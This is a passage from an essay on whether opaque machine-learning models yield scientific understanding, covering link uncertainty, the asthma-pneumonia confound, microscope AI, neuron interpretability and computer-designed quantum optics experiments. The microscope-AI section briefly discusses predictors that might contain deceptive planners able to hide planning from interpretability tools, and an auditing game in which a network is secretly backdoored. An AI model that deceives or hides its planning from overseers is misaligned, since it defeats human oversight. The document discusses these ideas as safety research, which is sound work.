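Räz and Beisbart also argue that nobody fully understands why deep networks succeed on new cases. In one experiment, researchers shuffled the labels on a set of training pictures, so that the labels no longer had anything to do with what the pictures showed. Networks still learned the labels, which was possible only by memorising them. Yet the same kinds of network, trained on the correct labels, do well on pictures they have never encountered. The existing theory of learning could not account for the difference, and later work has only partly explained it. Räz and Beisbart argue that as long as people don't know why a network predicts well, it may be succeeding for reasons that have nothing to do with the causes of the phenomenon.

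They answer the objection that this is just link uncertainty again by arguing that the two problems cannot be cleanly separated. Someone who finds out that a network relies on snow learns something about the network, and also learns that it is poorly connected to wolves. This seems to be the weak point in Sullivan's contrast. Her fourth step already assumes that people can find out roughly which features a network uses, so the remaining disagreement is about how much they need to know.

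### What the model is a model of

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech also think that opacity needs finer distinctions. They agree that some details, like the colour of the ink on a map, don't affect understanding. But the connections a map shows between places are more than a detail of how someone drew it. Tamir and Shech propose a separate category for details of this kind, which can matter to the subject in general but not for a particular purpose.

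In her reply, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan says that whether a detail is relevant always depends on what someone is trying to understand. A subway map has to connect the right stations, but it can use lines on paper or a list of pairs. The programming language behind a neural network is usually irrelevant to understanding a disease, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know why the network keeps crashing. Sullivan concedes that knowing which features a network relies on is often important for reducing link uncertainty, and she agrees with Tamir and Shech that it is reassuring when several interpretability methods identify the same features.

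Their deeper disagreement is about what people understand when they use such a model. Tamir and Shech suggest that people understand the relationships between features represented in the data. On this view, Deep Patient might help people understand which entries in the records go with which diagnoses, but it would be inappropriate to expect it to explain why. Sullivan accepts that this is sometimes all researchers want. Usually, though, they study the data to learn about patients. She says that the model prompts an explanation, which people then have to support with other evidence, and that the two together provide understanding.

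This answer makes her position easier to defend but more modest. If the explanation consists of a hypothesis people form and evidence they gather elsewhere, the network has contributed only a suggestion. Its role is then close to what Krenn and colleagues call a resource of inspiration.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with Schelling's model. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats networks as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful even though they hardly resemble their subject. Jensen thinks this overstates the networks' role in explanation and that they are better seen as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity in observations without giving the mechanism behind it. The standard example is Johannes Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. It fitted the measurements very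 well, but physicists could not explain why it worked until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom.

Schelling had a mechanism but lacked evidence that it operated in real cities, whereas the makers of Deep Patient had evidence from hundreds of thousands of real patients but no mechanism. Jensen therefore attributes the lack of understanding to mechanism uncertainty, meaning that people do not know which causes lie behind the dependencies the model has found. *Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026) reaches a related view from the same comparison. It argues that people can build such models with little regard to the theories of the field, which helps to explain why the finished model contains no mechanism that a specialist would recognise.

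Jensen's description fits Deep Patient better than the comparison with Schelling does, but the concept of link uncertainty is still needed. A network can be firmly based on data about the wrong thing. The dating photographs were real, but they recorded how people present themselves as well as the shape of their faces. Researchers need to know what a pattern reflects before they look for the mechanism behind it.

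### Using an opaque model to find ideas

Despite these objections, people can use an opaque model to decide what to study. Duede relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream and an experiment then supports it, nobody has to ask whether dreams are reliable. Duede argues that scientists can use a network in the same way, and that its opacity doesn't affect whether they should believe the final claim if they justify that claim independently.

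In the clearest case, mathematicians proved a relation between properties of knots after seeing that a neural network could predict one property from others. This led them to a conjecture, which they corrected when they found counterexamples. The proof does not mention the network, so nothing about the network could cast doubt on the theorem.

His other example is the location of aftershocks. Researchers divided the ground into cells about five kilometres across and trained a network to predict which cells would have an aftershock between one second and one year after a large earthquake. They scored each method on how reliably it ranked cells that had an aftershock above cells that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85.

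The high score showed that the locations were far more predictable than the theory suggested. The researchers then compared the network's map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities, which did not require examining the network's inner workings. Three of these quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. All three measure how the earthquake changed the stress in the rock, and geophysicists had not thought them relevant.

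Duede says that the revised theory stands on its own because it fits basic physics, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did. That is the right standard, but showing that a quantity accounts for the network's predictions explains only the network. To show that the quantity also helps explain aftershocks, researchers have to test it against real ones, preferably from earthquakes that were not used to train the network.

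Duede acknowledges a limit to this argument. When the network's output is itself the finding, rather than a clue to one, it may have no independent justification, and opacity becomes a problem again. His example is protein structure prediction. Laboratory tests can check a particular structure, but much of the appeal of the predictions is that biologists can often skip those tests.

### What people can recover from a model without opening it

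In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) ask what scientists can learn from a predictive model itself. Their mathematical answer gives a precise version of Tamir and Shech's idea.

Freiesleben and colleagues begin with data on students in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A simple model predicts a student's mathematics grade from their Portuguese grade. It predicts 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade and adds 0.77 for every point above that average. A neural network that uses all the available information about the students, such as their age and their parents' education, has an average squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the simple model. But unlike the numbers in the simple model, no single number in the network stands for anything in particular, because its effect depends on all the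 others. The researchers therefore study the model as a whole, whereas supporters of microscope AI would rather interpret its individual parts.

What an ideal model represents depends on how its makers penalise errors. Suppose they penalise the square of the error. If several students have exactly the same recorded features *x* but different grades, the single guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of their grades. So the best possible model *m* satisfies

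*m*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*]

where *Y* is the grade, *X* stands for all the features, and E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] is the average of *Y* among cases with features *x*. Statisticians call this a conditional expectation. Other penalties lead to other targets. With the absolute size of the error, for instance, the best guess is the median.

Now suppose that a researcher wants to know the average mathematics grade of students with a particular grade in Portuguese. The network does not answer that directly, because it also takes in every other feature. But the researcher can take the students who have that Portuguese grade, run the model on each of them and average the results. If *A* is the Portuguese grade, then

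E[*Y* | *A* = *a*] = E[*m*(*X*) | *A* = *a*]

The equation means that averaging within small groups, then averaging those results weighted by group size, gives the same result as averaging over everyone at once.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of procedure a property descriptor. More generally, researchers have to state their question precisely, show that a perfect model could answer it, design a calculation that extracts the answer, run it on real data and estimate the error. The calculation also has to be continuous, meaning a model close to the perfect one gives an answer close to the right one.

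The error arises because the trained model differs from the perfect one and because researchers have only a limited number of cases to average over. In the school example, the estimates were reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range there were few students and the uncertainty was large, and most of that uncertainty came from the model. Calculating the total uncertainty relies on the untestable assumption that the training method would be right on average over many datasets.

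The averages must include only realistic cases. Many interpretability methods shuffle one feature while holding the others fixed, which can produce a ten-year-old with a sixteen-year-old's school record. An engineer may want to know how the network handles such a case, but the result is not evidence about students.

This result partly supports Sullivan, because people can learn something about the world from a network that remains opaque. But they learn about the joint distribution of the data, that is, how often combinations of features and outcomes occur together. The descriptor can show that students who do well in Portuguese also tend to do well in mathematics, but generally not whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise their mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues say that answering causal questions requires experiments or further assumptions, though a predictive model can help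 if researchers already know which other variables to account for.

### A worked example: asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, medical researchers built models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. They hoped that low-risk patients could recover at home and leave hospital beds for people who needed them more. The most accurate model was a neural network, but using it could have led to a serious mistake. The following example reproduces that mistake with invented numbers.

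A hospital has records of 10,000 patients with pneumonia, of whom 1,000 also have asthma. Among the patients with asthma, 36 of the 400 over 65 die, as do 24 of the 600 younger ones. Among the 9,000 patients without asthma, 840 of the 6,000 over 65 die, as do 150 of the 3,000 younger ones.

Engineers train a network to predict patients' risk of death from their age group and whether they have asthma, and it learns the death rates perfectly. For patients with asthma, it predicts a risk of 9 per cent if they are over 65 and 4 per cent if they are younger. For patients without asthma, it predicts 14 and 5 per cent. These predictions stay correct for new patients as long as the hospital admits the same sort of people and treats them in the same way.

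A researcher then uses a property descriptor to find the average risk for each group. Since 40 per cent of the patients with asthma are over 65, their average is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6 per cent. Two thirds of the others are over 65, so their average is ⅔ × 14 + ⅓ × 5 = 11 per cent. The descriptor is correct too, since both figures exactly match the records of 60 deaths among the 1,000 patients with asthma and 990 among the 9,000 others.

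Among people with pneumonia, those with asthma have the lower death rate in both age groups. Allowing for age therefore does not correct the mistaken conclusion that asthma is protective and that these patients can safely do without special care. The comparison leaves out the treatment they received.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 36 | 4% |
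| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Without asthma | Intensive | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 8,100 | 972 | 12% |

Patients with asthma die twice as often as the others under either kind of care, even though they are younger on average. They do better overall because the hospital sends nine in ten of them to intensive care, compared with one in ten of the others. Suppose that within each group, doctors chose patients for intensive care without regard to age or anything else that affects survival. If the hospital then acted on the false conclusion and gave every patient with asthma ordinary care, about 240 of the next 1,000 patients with asthma would die instead of 60.

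Two incompatible explanations fit what the network learned. Either asthma protects people, or it harms them and intensive care more than makes up for the harm. The network's accuracy cannot show which is true, because both imply the same death rates for the same patients. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this problem is usual in the kind of data where machine learning does best, which has a great many indirect measurements. Many different mechanisms would produce nearly the same observations, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent story about them is enough to show that someone has found the right mechanism.

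Räz and Beisbart think that mathematical guarantees of how well a network performs on new cases would make it less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Such a guarantee would not help in this example, because the pattern is not accidental and holds for every new patient until someone changes the treatment in response to it. A complete account of the network's inner workings would correctly show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but it would not explain why asthma is linked to lower risk in the data.

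It might, however, make a doctor suspicious. In the real case, according to Sullivan, researchers found that a more readable, rule-based model trained on the same data gave pneumonia patients with asthma a very low risk of death. People who knew how hospitals work could explain that the risk was low because these patients went straight to intensive care. The original project had assumed that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home, which was a dangerous assumption for these patients.

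This episode gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The explanation came from knowledge about hospitals, as Sullivan's account would suggest, but people knew there was something to explain only because they could read one of the models. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied interpretability methods to the neural network. The researchers inferred that it had probably learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use it on patients.

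## What microscope AI assumes about understanding

The pneumonia researchers seem to have judged their neural network without looking inside it. In microscope AI, researchers train a network in order to look inside it. Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher who described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, assessed the proposal a year later in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020).

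In Hubinger's 2020 version, researchers first train a model to predict data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it is only predicting and not planning. They then use these tools to find out what it has learned, and people rely on that knowledge when they make decisions. With Google Translate, for example, a linguist might look for what the program has learned about how languages show who did what to whom.

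### Why look inside a predictor instead of building an agent

Olah prefers microscopes for safety reasons. Agents take actions in the world, and one with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thinks no universal law compels anyone to build agents, although many people who worry about advanced AI assume that someone has to. A model that people only look inside takes no actions, and nobody trains it to influence the people studying it.

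Such a model might not remain a pure predictor. To predict a grandmaster's next chess move, for example, it may have to search for good moves itself. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger writes that any model that can identify the best action for someone probably has to run such a search, and he leaves open whether there is a sensible line between modelling the world and planning. He also cites an argument by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive planners, though no computer could run the idealized predictor in that argument. The safety case therefore needs tools that can detect planning before the model can hide it.

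Olah himself doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. He placed most of his hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking models for flaws before release. Microscopes might still have a chance if machine-learning researchers turned away from agents, or if one group of developers had a long enough lead to do without them.

Hubinger thinks the usefulness of microscope AI depends on the job. It cannot control a robot's fingers, or make small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. It might be enough for running a company or directing research, where decisions are few and each deserves a person's attention. AI companies have since put much of their effort into agents, as Olah expected. That matters less in science, at least when people want understanding from it.

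As a way to gain understanding, the proposal needs something like the following to be true.

1. The model has learned real structure in its subject, and not just a shortcut that gives the right answers.
2. It stores that structure in parts that people can examine separately.
3. Human concepts can express what the parts represent.
4. People can take in the resulting account, even if it is very long.
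5. Knowing what is in the model gives people knowledge of the world.

### Real structure or a shortcut

Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, however it makes them. Suppose researchers train one on hourly water levels in a harbour, measured from the average level, where the tide rises and falls in a smooth wave every 12 hours and 25 minutes. The network could predict the next hour almost perfectly with one line of arithmetic:

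next level = 1.75 × current level − previous level

If high tide is 1 metre above average, the level an hour earlier was 0.875 metres. The rule gives 1.75 − 0.875 = 0.875 metres for the next hour, which is right. The rule works because every smooth wave of this kind fits a rule of this form, and 1.75 is the number for a period of about 12 hours and 25 minutes.

People who opened the network would find the number 1.75 and could work out the tide's period from it with some trigonometry. In that sense, the network has learned something real about the tide, though nothing in it looks like a clock or a moon. If a storm pushed an extra half metre of water into the harbour, however, the rule would treat the extra water as part of the tide and make wrong predictions.

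A microscope can help to expose crude shortcuts, such as the snow behind the wolves. Olah compares a network to a telescope, which people easily forget about until there is a scratch on the lens. He adds that a telescope's flaws stand out once people have a better one to compare it with, and that most of what researchers learn from looking at networks' representations comes from such surprises and comparisons. But a second network trained on the same hospital records would also have learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death, because that pattern was really in the records and was not a flaw in the network.

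People can also find real structure in a network that it does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to language models that encode grammatical and other linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them. To show that a prediction depends on a piece of information, researchers have to remove or change that information and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

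### Separable parts

Olah's hope rests on an intuition that networks learn meaningful features, which people can find if they are willing to inspect every neuron. A neuron is a small calculating unit in the network that takes in numbers from other units and passes on a single number, its activation.

For years the evidence looked bad for microscope AI's assumption that people can understand what a network has learned. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

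Suppose, for example, that a network has two neurons but has to keep track of cars, cats and rain. It can represent a car by the pair of activations (1, 0), a cat by (−0.5, 0.87) and rain by (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a car, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the car's pair and adds the results. A car scores 1, while a cat or rain scores −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. The checks for cats and rain work the same way.

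Two neurons can therefore hold three concepts, as long as the concepts seldom occur together. If a car and a cat appear at once, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each concept scores only about 0.5. Someone trying to read the network can't distinguish cats from rain using the first neuron alone, because its activation is the same for both.

If large networks work like this, researchers have to train a second model to separate the concepts, so they end up studying a model of a model. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Hu and colleagues note that autoencoders trained separately on the same network may find different features, though the broader regions those features occupy are more stable.

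Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He and Olah had found the original example of superposition in 2019. When they first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it on the same data and at the same size, but with design improvements that other researchers had since made for different reasons. He could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer.

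In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons by their most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as one job.

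A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on another Qwen model. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they were studying, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some had a mixture of roles. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. That model was right 95 per cent of the time, but this was against random text, most of which is unrelated to any particular neuron.

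Support has also come from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can trace a model's computations through ordinary neurons, using no more of them than they would autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to John the Gospel writer, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

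Other researchers are less impressed. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes Cammarata's new view that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

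The figures of 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still have no idea how the neurons together produce an answer, much as a person can know every word in a physics textbook and not follow the physics. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why the connections may be hard to read even when the parts are clear. Many features have to share a narrow channel, so two that never occur together can still have a strong connection that does nothing useful. In the example with two neurons, a cat scores −0.5 on the check for rain only because there was no room to keep cats and rain separate.

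Switching a part off does not necessarily reveal its role either. Hu and colleagues compare this to experiments on zebra finches, in which the bird's song falls apart at once when a certain brain region is briefly silenced, but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region also disrupts other regions, so the effect does not simply show what the silenced region does. Language models can also compensate for missing parts.

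The 2026 findings make it much more plausible that people can examine a network piece by piece. But they mostly concern pictures and ordinary text, and a scientific explanation usually depends on how things relate to each other. Knowing that one neuron tracks temperature and another tracks pressure would not explain why heating a gas raises its pressure.

### Concepts that people can express

Olah conjectured that the clarity of a network's concepts falls and then rises as models improve. Very simple models are easy to read. For instance, a straight-line formula that predicts a student's grade has two numbers with obvious meanings. Somewhat larger models are confusing, he suggests, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Concepts then become clearer as models approach human ability. Beyond that level, he expects them to stay clear but become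 increasingly alien to people.

His evidence for the rising part was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image network. But the two networks differ in both design and power, so the comparison can't show which one made InceptionV1 easier to interpret. Cammarata's experiment comes closer to testing this, because he trained the improved InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. All the versions were broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large version had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This suggests that a lack of capacity leads to coarse concepts rather than muddled ones, and that much of the earlier confusion came from poor designs and poor tools.

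The alien part matters more to science, but surveys of neurons are a weak test of it because they count a neuron as understood when a person or a program can say what it does in familiar terms. An engineer in 1820 who found a neuron that tracked the entropy of steam would probably have dismissed it as a meaningless mixture of temperature and volume, because nobody had the concept of entropy yet. If a model has learned a comparable concept, the neuron for it may well be among the 2 to 4 per cent that Cammarata does not yet understand, so a scientist might want to begin with those.

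The example also suggests that people can eventually come to understand "alien" concepts. Physicists eventually learned to think in terms of entropy, much as Pauli expected them to get used to Heisenberg's abstract quantum mechanics. Chess programs are a natural place to look for such teachable concepts, because they play better than any human and people can test a new idea at the board.

Hubinger thinks interpretability might not decline at all past human level if people had AI systems to help them read the model. That would solve the problem for safety checks, where a trustworthy assistant may only need to find whatever is dangerous. For people to understand the concept, the assistant would also have to explain it to them, which would make the microscope similar to the teaching machine that Krenn and Champion would rather build.

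### An account as long as an operating system

Even if every part has a clear meaning, there may be too many parts. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues in his blog post *Take 1* (2022) that a network is always much bigger than a person's model of it and uses the extra size. A few large flows of information determine much of the output, smaller ones adjust the result, and still smaller ones adjust it further.

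Steiner again uses InceptionV1 as his example. Researchers can work out how it detects curves, and might use that to find out how it detects fur texture or the shape of a nose, and eventually how it tells dogs from cats. But Steiner expects that if they tested their account by swapping the network's perception of dogs and cats, the swap would be brittle and some information would leak through connections they had left out.

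One commenter replied that perhaps a fifth of the circuits do four fifths of the work, so understanding those would be enough for many purposes. Steiner agreed that this might be true if "work" means reducing prediction error. But he thinks much of a language model's capability lies in the last tiny improvements in its predictions, which are also the hardest to understand.

Olah responds to worries about size by accepting that a description of a network might be very long. He imagines interpretability as a compiler run in reverse. A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a machine, and interpretability would turn a network into readable code. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but people could understand it and it would be faithful to the network.

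*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, measures how many neurons each of 23 language models has to keep active for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

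Those figures imply that the largest model has about 1.3 million neurons. A person who spent one minute on each would need about eleven years of full-time work, not counting the connections between them. Some models in use are much larger than Gemma 3. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

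The comparison with Linux is more apt than it may seem, because hardly anyone understands the whole kernel, yet the people who look after its different parts can together repair and extend it. If a community can understand something that no member fully understands, as Ting and colleagues hold for astronomy, then a very long account of a network could count as understood too. But people wrote Linux in named, commented sections so that others could read it, and a network has no such sections.

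How hard a network is to read depends partly on its subject. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that any system trained on everything people have written will be hard to read, whatever its design, because it has to represent everything people write about. A network that predicts one harbour's tides has much less to represent. This favours training a microscope on a narrow scientific subject over trying to read an entire general language model.

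A scientist can also use an explanation that leaves things out, which would be unsafe for someone checking a model for hidden dangers. Kinetic theory, for example, explains a great deal while ignoring the size of molecules. Researchers can find out how much accuracy a simplified explanation loses by using it to make predictions and comparing its errors with the network's. In the aftershock study, the summary based on three measures of stress lost very little. Some subjects may have no such summary, and Steiner's objection would apply fully to those.

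### From the model to the world

Olah wrote that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". This is plausible, but understanding the data doesn't always mean understanding the world. The neuron that adds "John" connects a password cracker with a Gospel, but we can learn from this only that the two share a name. Cammarata describes another neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". We can learn something about English abbreviations and about training from this neuron's history, but nothing about home repairs.

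Philosophers had a similar argument about ordinary microscopes. Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science should aim only to fit what people can observe, denied that we see through a microscope, because people cannot shrink to look at a paramecium the way they can travel to Jupiter to look at the moons a telescope shows them. Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, defends the belief that microscopes show what is really there. In the chapter, a positivist who trusts only direct observation objects that people believe what the lens shows only because of a theory.

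Hacking answers that microscopists rely on more than a theory of optics, because they also intervene on what they are looking at. A biologist can inject fluid into one part of a cell and watch that part change. Microscopists can also make a grid large enough to see, shrink it, and check through the microscope that it still has the same shape. Hacking also argues that it would be an absurd coincidence if two instruments that work on quite different physical principles produced the same false image. For example, small dark bodies in blood platelets show up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope.

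In microscope AI, it is easy to confuse the specimen with the lens. Researchers who silence a neuron and watch the output change have intervened on the network. For a safety researcher studying the network, this is like injecting the cell under a microscope. A doctor studying pneumonia is using the network as the lens, so the equivalent intervention would be a clinical trial, in which researchers change a patient's treatment.

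The grid has a fairly close counterpart in the auditing game, which Olah's team at OpenAI used. One researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and a second tests the interpretability tools by trying to find the alteration with them alone. Researchers can test the whole chain from the world to the reader by training a network on data that follow a law they already know, such as simulated orbits, and seeing whether they can recover that law from the network.

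Independent instruments are harder to find. If two interpretability methods find the same feature in one network, the feature is probably not an artefact of either method, but both methods depend on that network. Several networks trained on the same hospital records are hardly more independent, since they could all produce the same false result, that asthma protects people. The nearest equivalent to using both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope would be to use two networks trained on different kinds of evidence, such as hospital records and laboratory measurements, or a network and a direct measurement.

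In *Experience generalized*, the philosopher of science John Norton thinks that Hacking used the wrong standard when he asked whether people see through a microscope. For Norton, observation gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection to the thing observed, which need not include human senses. A network trained on measurements can have such a connection. Deep Patient had one, but it ran through doctors' decisions about which tests to order, so the connection alone did not establish whether the network had detected the disease or the doctors' suspicions.

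In their November 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues offer five practical principles for moving from an observation inside a network to a claim about its mechanism. Researchers should treat their choice of what to study (neurons, features or whole circuits) as a hypothesis. They should also check that the network uses the information they find, establish what each part does and not only that it matters, work out how the parts depend on one another, and see what stays the same across different networks and conditions.

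Following all five would provide a well-supported account of the network. Hu and colleagues insist that this account is still only a source of hypotheses about the world, because a model can compute its answers by a different process from the one that produced its training data. Only evidence from outside the model can show whether the two processes correspond. Sullivan describes much the same requirement as reducing link uncertainty, but Hu and colleagues apply it to networks whose workings people already understand.

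Opening the network still helps, because researchers can make more definite predictions from a definite mechanism than from an accurate output. The harbour researchers can calculate from the number 1.75 that the tide has a period of about 12 hours and 25 minutes. Astronomical observations show that the Moon passes overhead about every 24 hours and 50 minutes, which is twice as long. Because the two figures come from independent sources, their agreement suggests that the Moon drives the tide. But the water might instead be sloshing back and forth in the harbour, with a period that happens to match. If so, a harbour of a different size and shape should have a different period, whereas a tide driven by the Moon should keep the same one. The researchers can check this with a tide gauge in the next harbour, but they can't confirm the Moon's role by experiment, because they can't move the Moon.

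## Case reports of scientists learning from models

The harbour network is an invented example with only one number to read, but scientists have also described real cases in which a computer's output led them to an idea. The useful questions about each case are what the system produced, how people got from that to an idea, whether the idea was new, and whether they could then use it without the machine. The last question reflects de Regt and Dieks's criterion.

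### An outlier among entangled photons

Entangled photons are particles of light whose properties are so closely linked that physicists can describe them only together. Physicists make them by shining a laser into a crystal that occasionally emits a pair. More complicated kinds of entanglement require many crystals, beam splitters and other parts, and guessing which arrangement will work is hard. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) estimate in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* that a typical setup with 15 parts has about 10^31 possible arrangements.

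Their program Melvin assembles virtual experiments from standard parts, calculates what each would produce and reports those that meet a target. In the search that led to the discovery, the physicists asked for three photons with any of a large range of entanglement structures. A structure is defined by the number of dimensions in which each photon is entangled with the other two.

Each virtual experiment began with two crystals, and each crystal produced a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. This suggested a limit of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. After about 50,000 hours of processor time, Melvin found 21 different structures. Twenty were within this limit, and one reached 10 dimensions.

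The computer contributed only that and the layout of the experiment. When the physicists studied the layout, they found that it relied on a technique that Zou, Wang and Mandel had pioneered in 1991. The physicists hadn't known about the technique, and nobody had put it in the toolbox, but the program's rules allowed a combination of parts that had the same effect.

Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016), in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, explain the idea with two crystals, only one of which emits a pair. The first crystal would send its photons along paths *a* and *d*, and the second would send its photons along *c* and *d*. If the physicists line up the two versions of path *d* perfectly, the photon there carries no trace of which crystal it came from. Its partner is then in a superposition of being in *a* and being in *c*. Physicists write the result as

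(|*a*⟩ + |*c*⟩)|*d*⟩ / √2

With more crystals, the same trick can entangle many photons in many dimensions. The technique was old, but Krenn and Hochrainer's team found that nobody had investigated it as a way to generate entanglement. They generalised it to many other cases themselves, and *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (Kysela, Erhard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated it in the laboratory. By de Regt and Dieks's standard, the physicists had gained new understanding.

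Melvin's designs were long sequences of optical parts, and because the program assembled them partly at random, they were far from the simplest that would work. Krenn and Champion say that it usually takes weeks to understand a design of this kind.

### Theseus and its readable graphs

Around 2019, Krenn's group wanted a more reliable way to learn from computer-made designs but could not say consistently what scientific understanding was. Krenn and Champion recall that de Regt's book gave them a definition they could build towards. They needed a program whose solutions people could apply elsewhere without a full calculation. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) presented the resulting algorithm, Theseus.

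Theseus represents an experiment as a graph, a set of dots joined by lines. Each dot is a path that a photon can take, and each line is a possible pair of photons in two paths. The line's colour shows the photons' state. Its weight is an amplitude, a number that can be negative and whose squared size gives a probability.

Physicists often keep only the runs in which every detector registers one photon. In the graph, those runs correspond to sets of lines that touch every dot exactly once. With four dots and one colour, there are three such sets. To find the amplitude of the outcome, one multiplies the weights within each set and adds the three products:

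ω(0000) = ω(*ab*)ω(*cd*) + ω(*ac*)ω(*bd*) + ω(*ad*)ω(*bc*)

If the first product is 0.2, the second −0.2 and the third zero, the total is zero and the outcome never occurs. A physicist can find that cancellation in the drawing, but would find it very hard to spot in a list of mirrors and crystals.

The algorithm begins with every possible line and adjusts the weights to minimise

*L*(ω) = (1 − *F*(ω)) + α|ω|₁

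Here *F* is the fidelity, which equals 1 when the graph produces exactly the desired state, and the second term penalises large weights. Once a solution is good enough, Theseus deletes a line and tries again with the smaller graph. It is fast enough to repeat this many times. It found 76 of a standard set of 81 entanglement structures in two hours, while an earlier search had found 51 in 150 processor hours.

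In one case the physicists wanted six photons in an equal superposition of "all in state 0", "all in state 1" and "all in state 2". Earlier work with graphs had shown that sources of this kind cannot produce the state perfectly without extra photons, because unwanted combinations always appear. Theseus reduced a graph of 135 lines to a small graph in which the three wanted combinations each have amplitude ω and a single unwanted combination has amplitude ω³.

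The unwanted combination therefore makes up about ω⁴/3 of the results, which is about 2 per cent if ω is 0.5 and about 0.13 per cent if ω is 0.25. However, the rate of useful events is proportional to ω², so halving ω cuts that rate to a quarter. The method gives some lines low weights and arranges them so that the unwanted combination needs more of those lines than the wanted ones do. Once people understood this, they could extend the method to more photons and more states without running the program again.

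Another design was a source of entangled pairs with extra detectors that signal when a pair has emerged. Such sources can give false alarms, in which the detectors fire but no pair comes out. In Theseus's graph, a false alarm could happen in two ways, whose amplitudes had opposite signs and cancelled. Krenn and colleagues write that nobody had explored this idea before, and they extended it by hand to pairs entangled in any number of dimensions.

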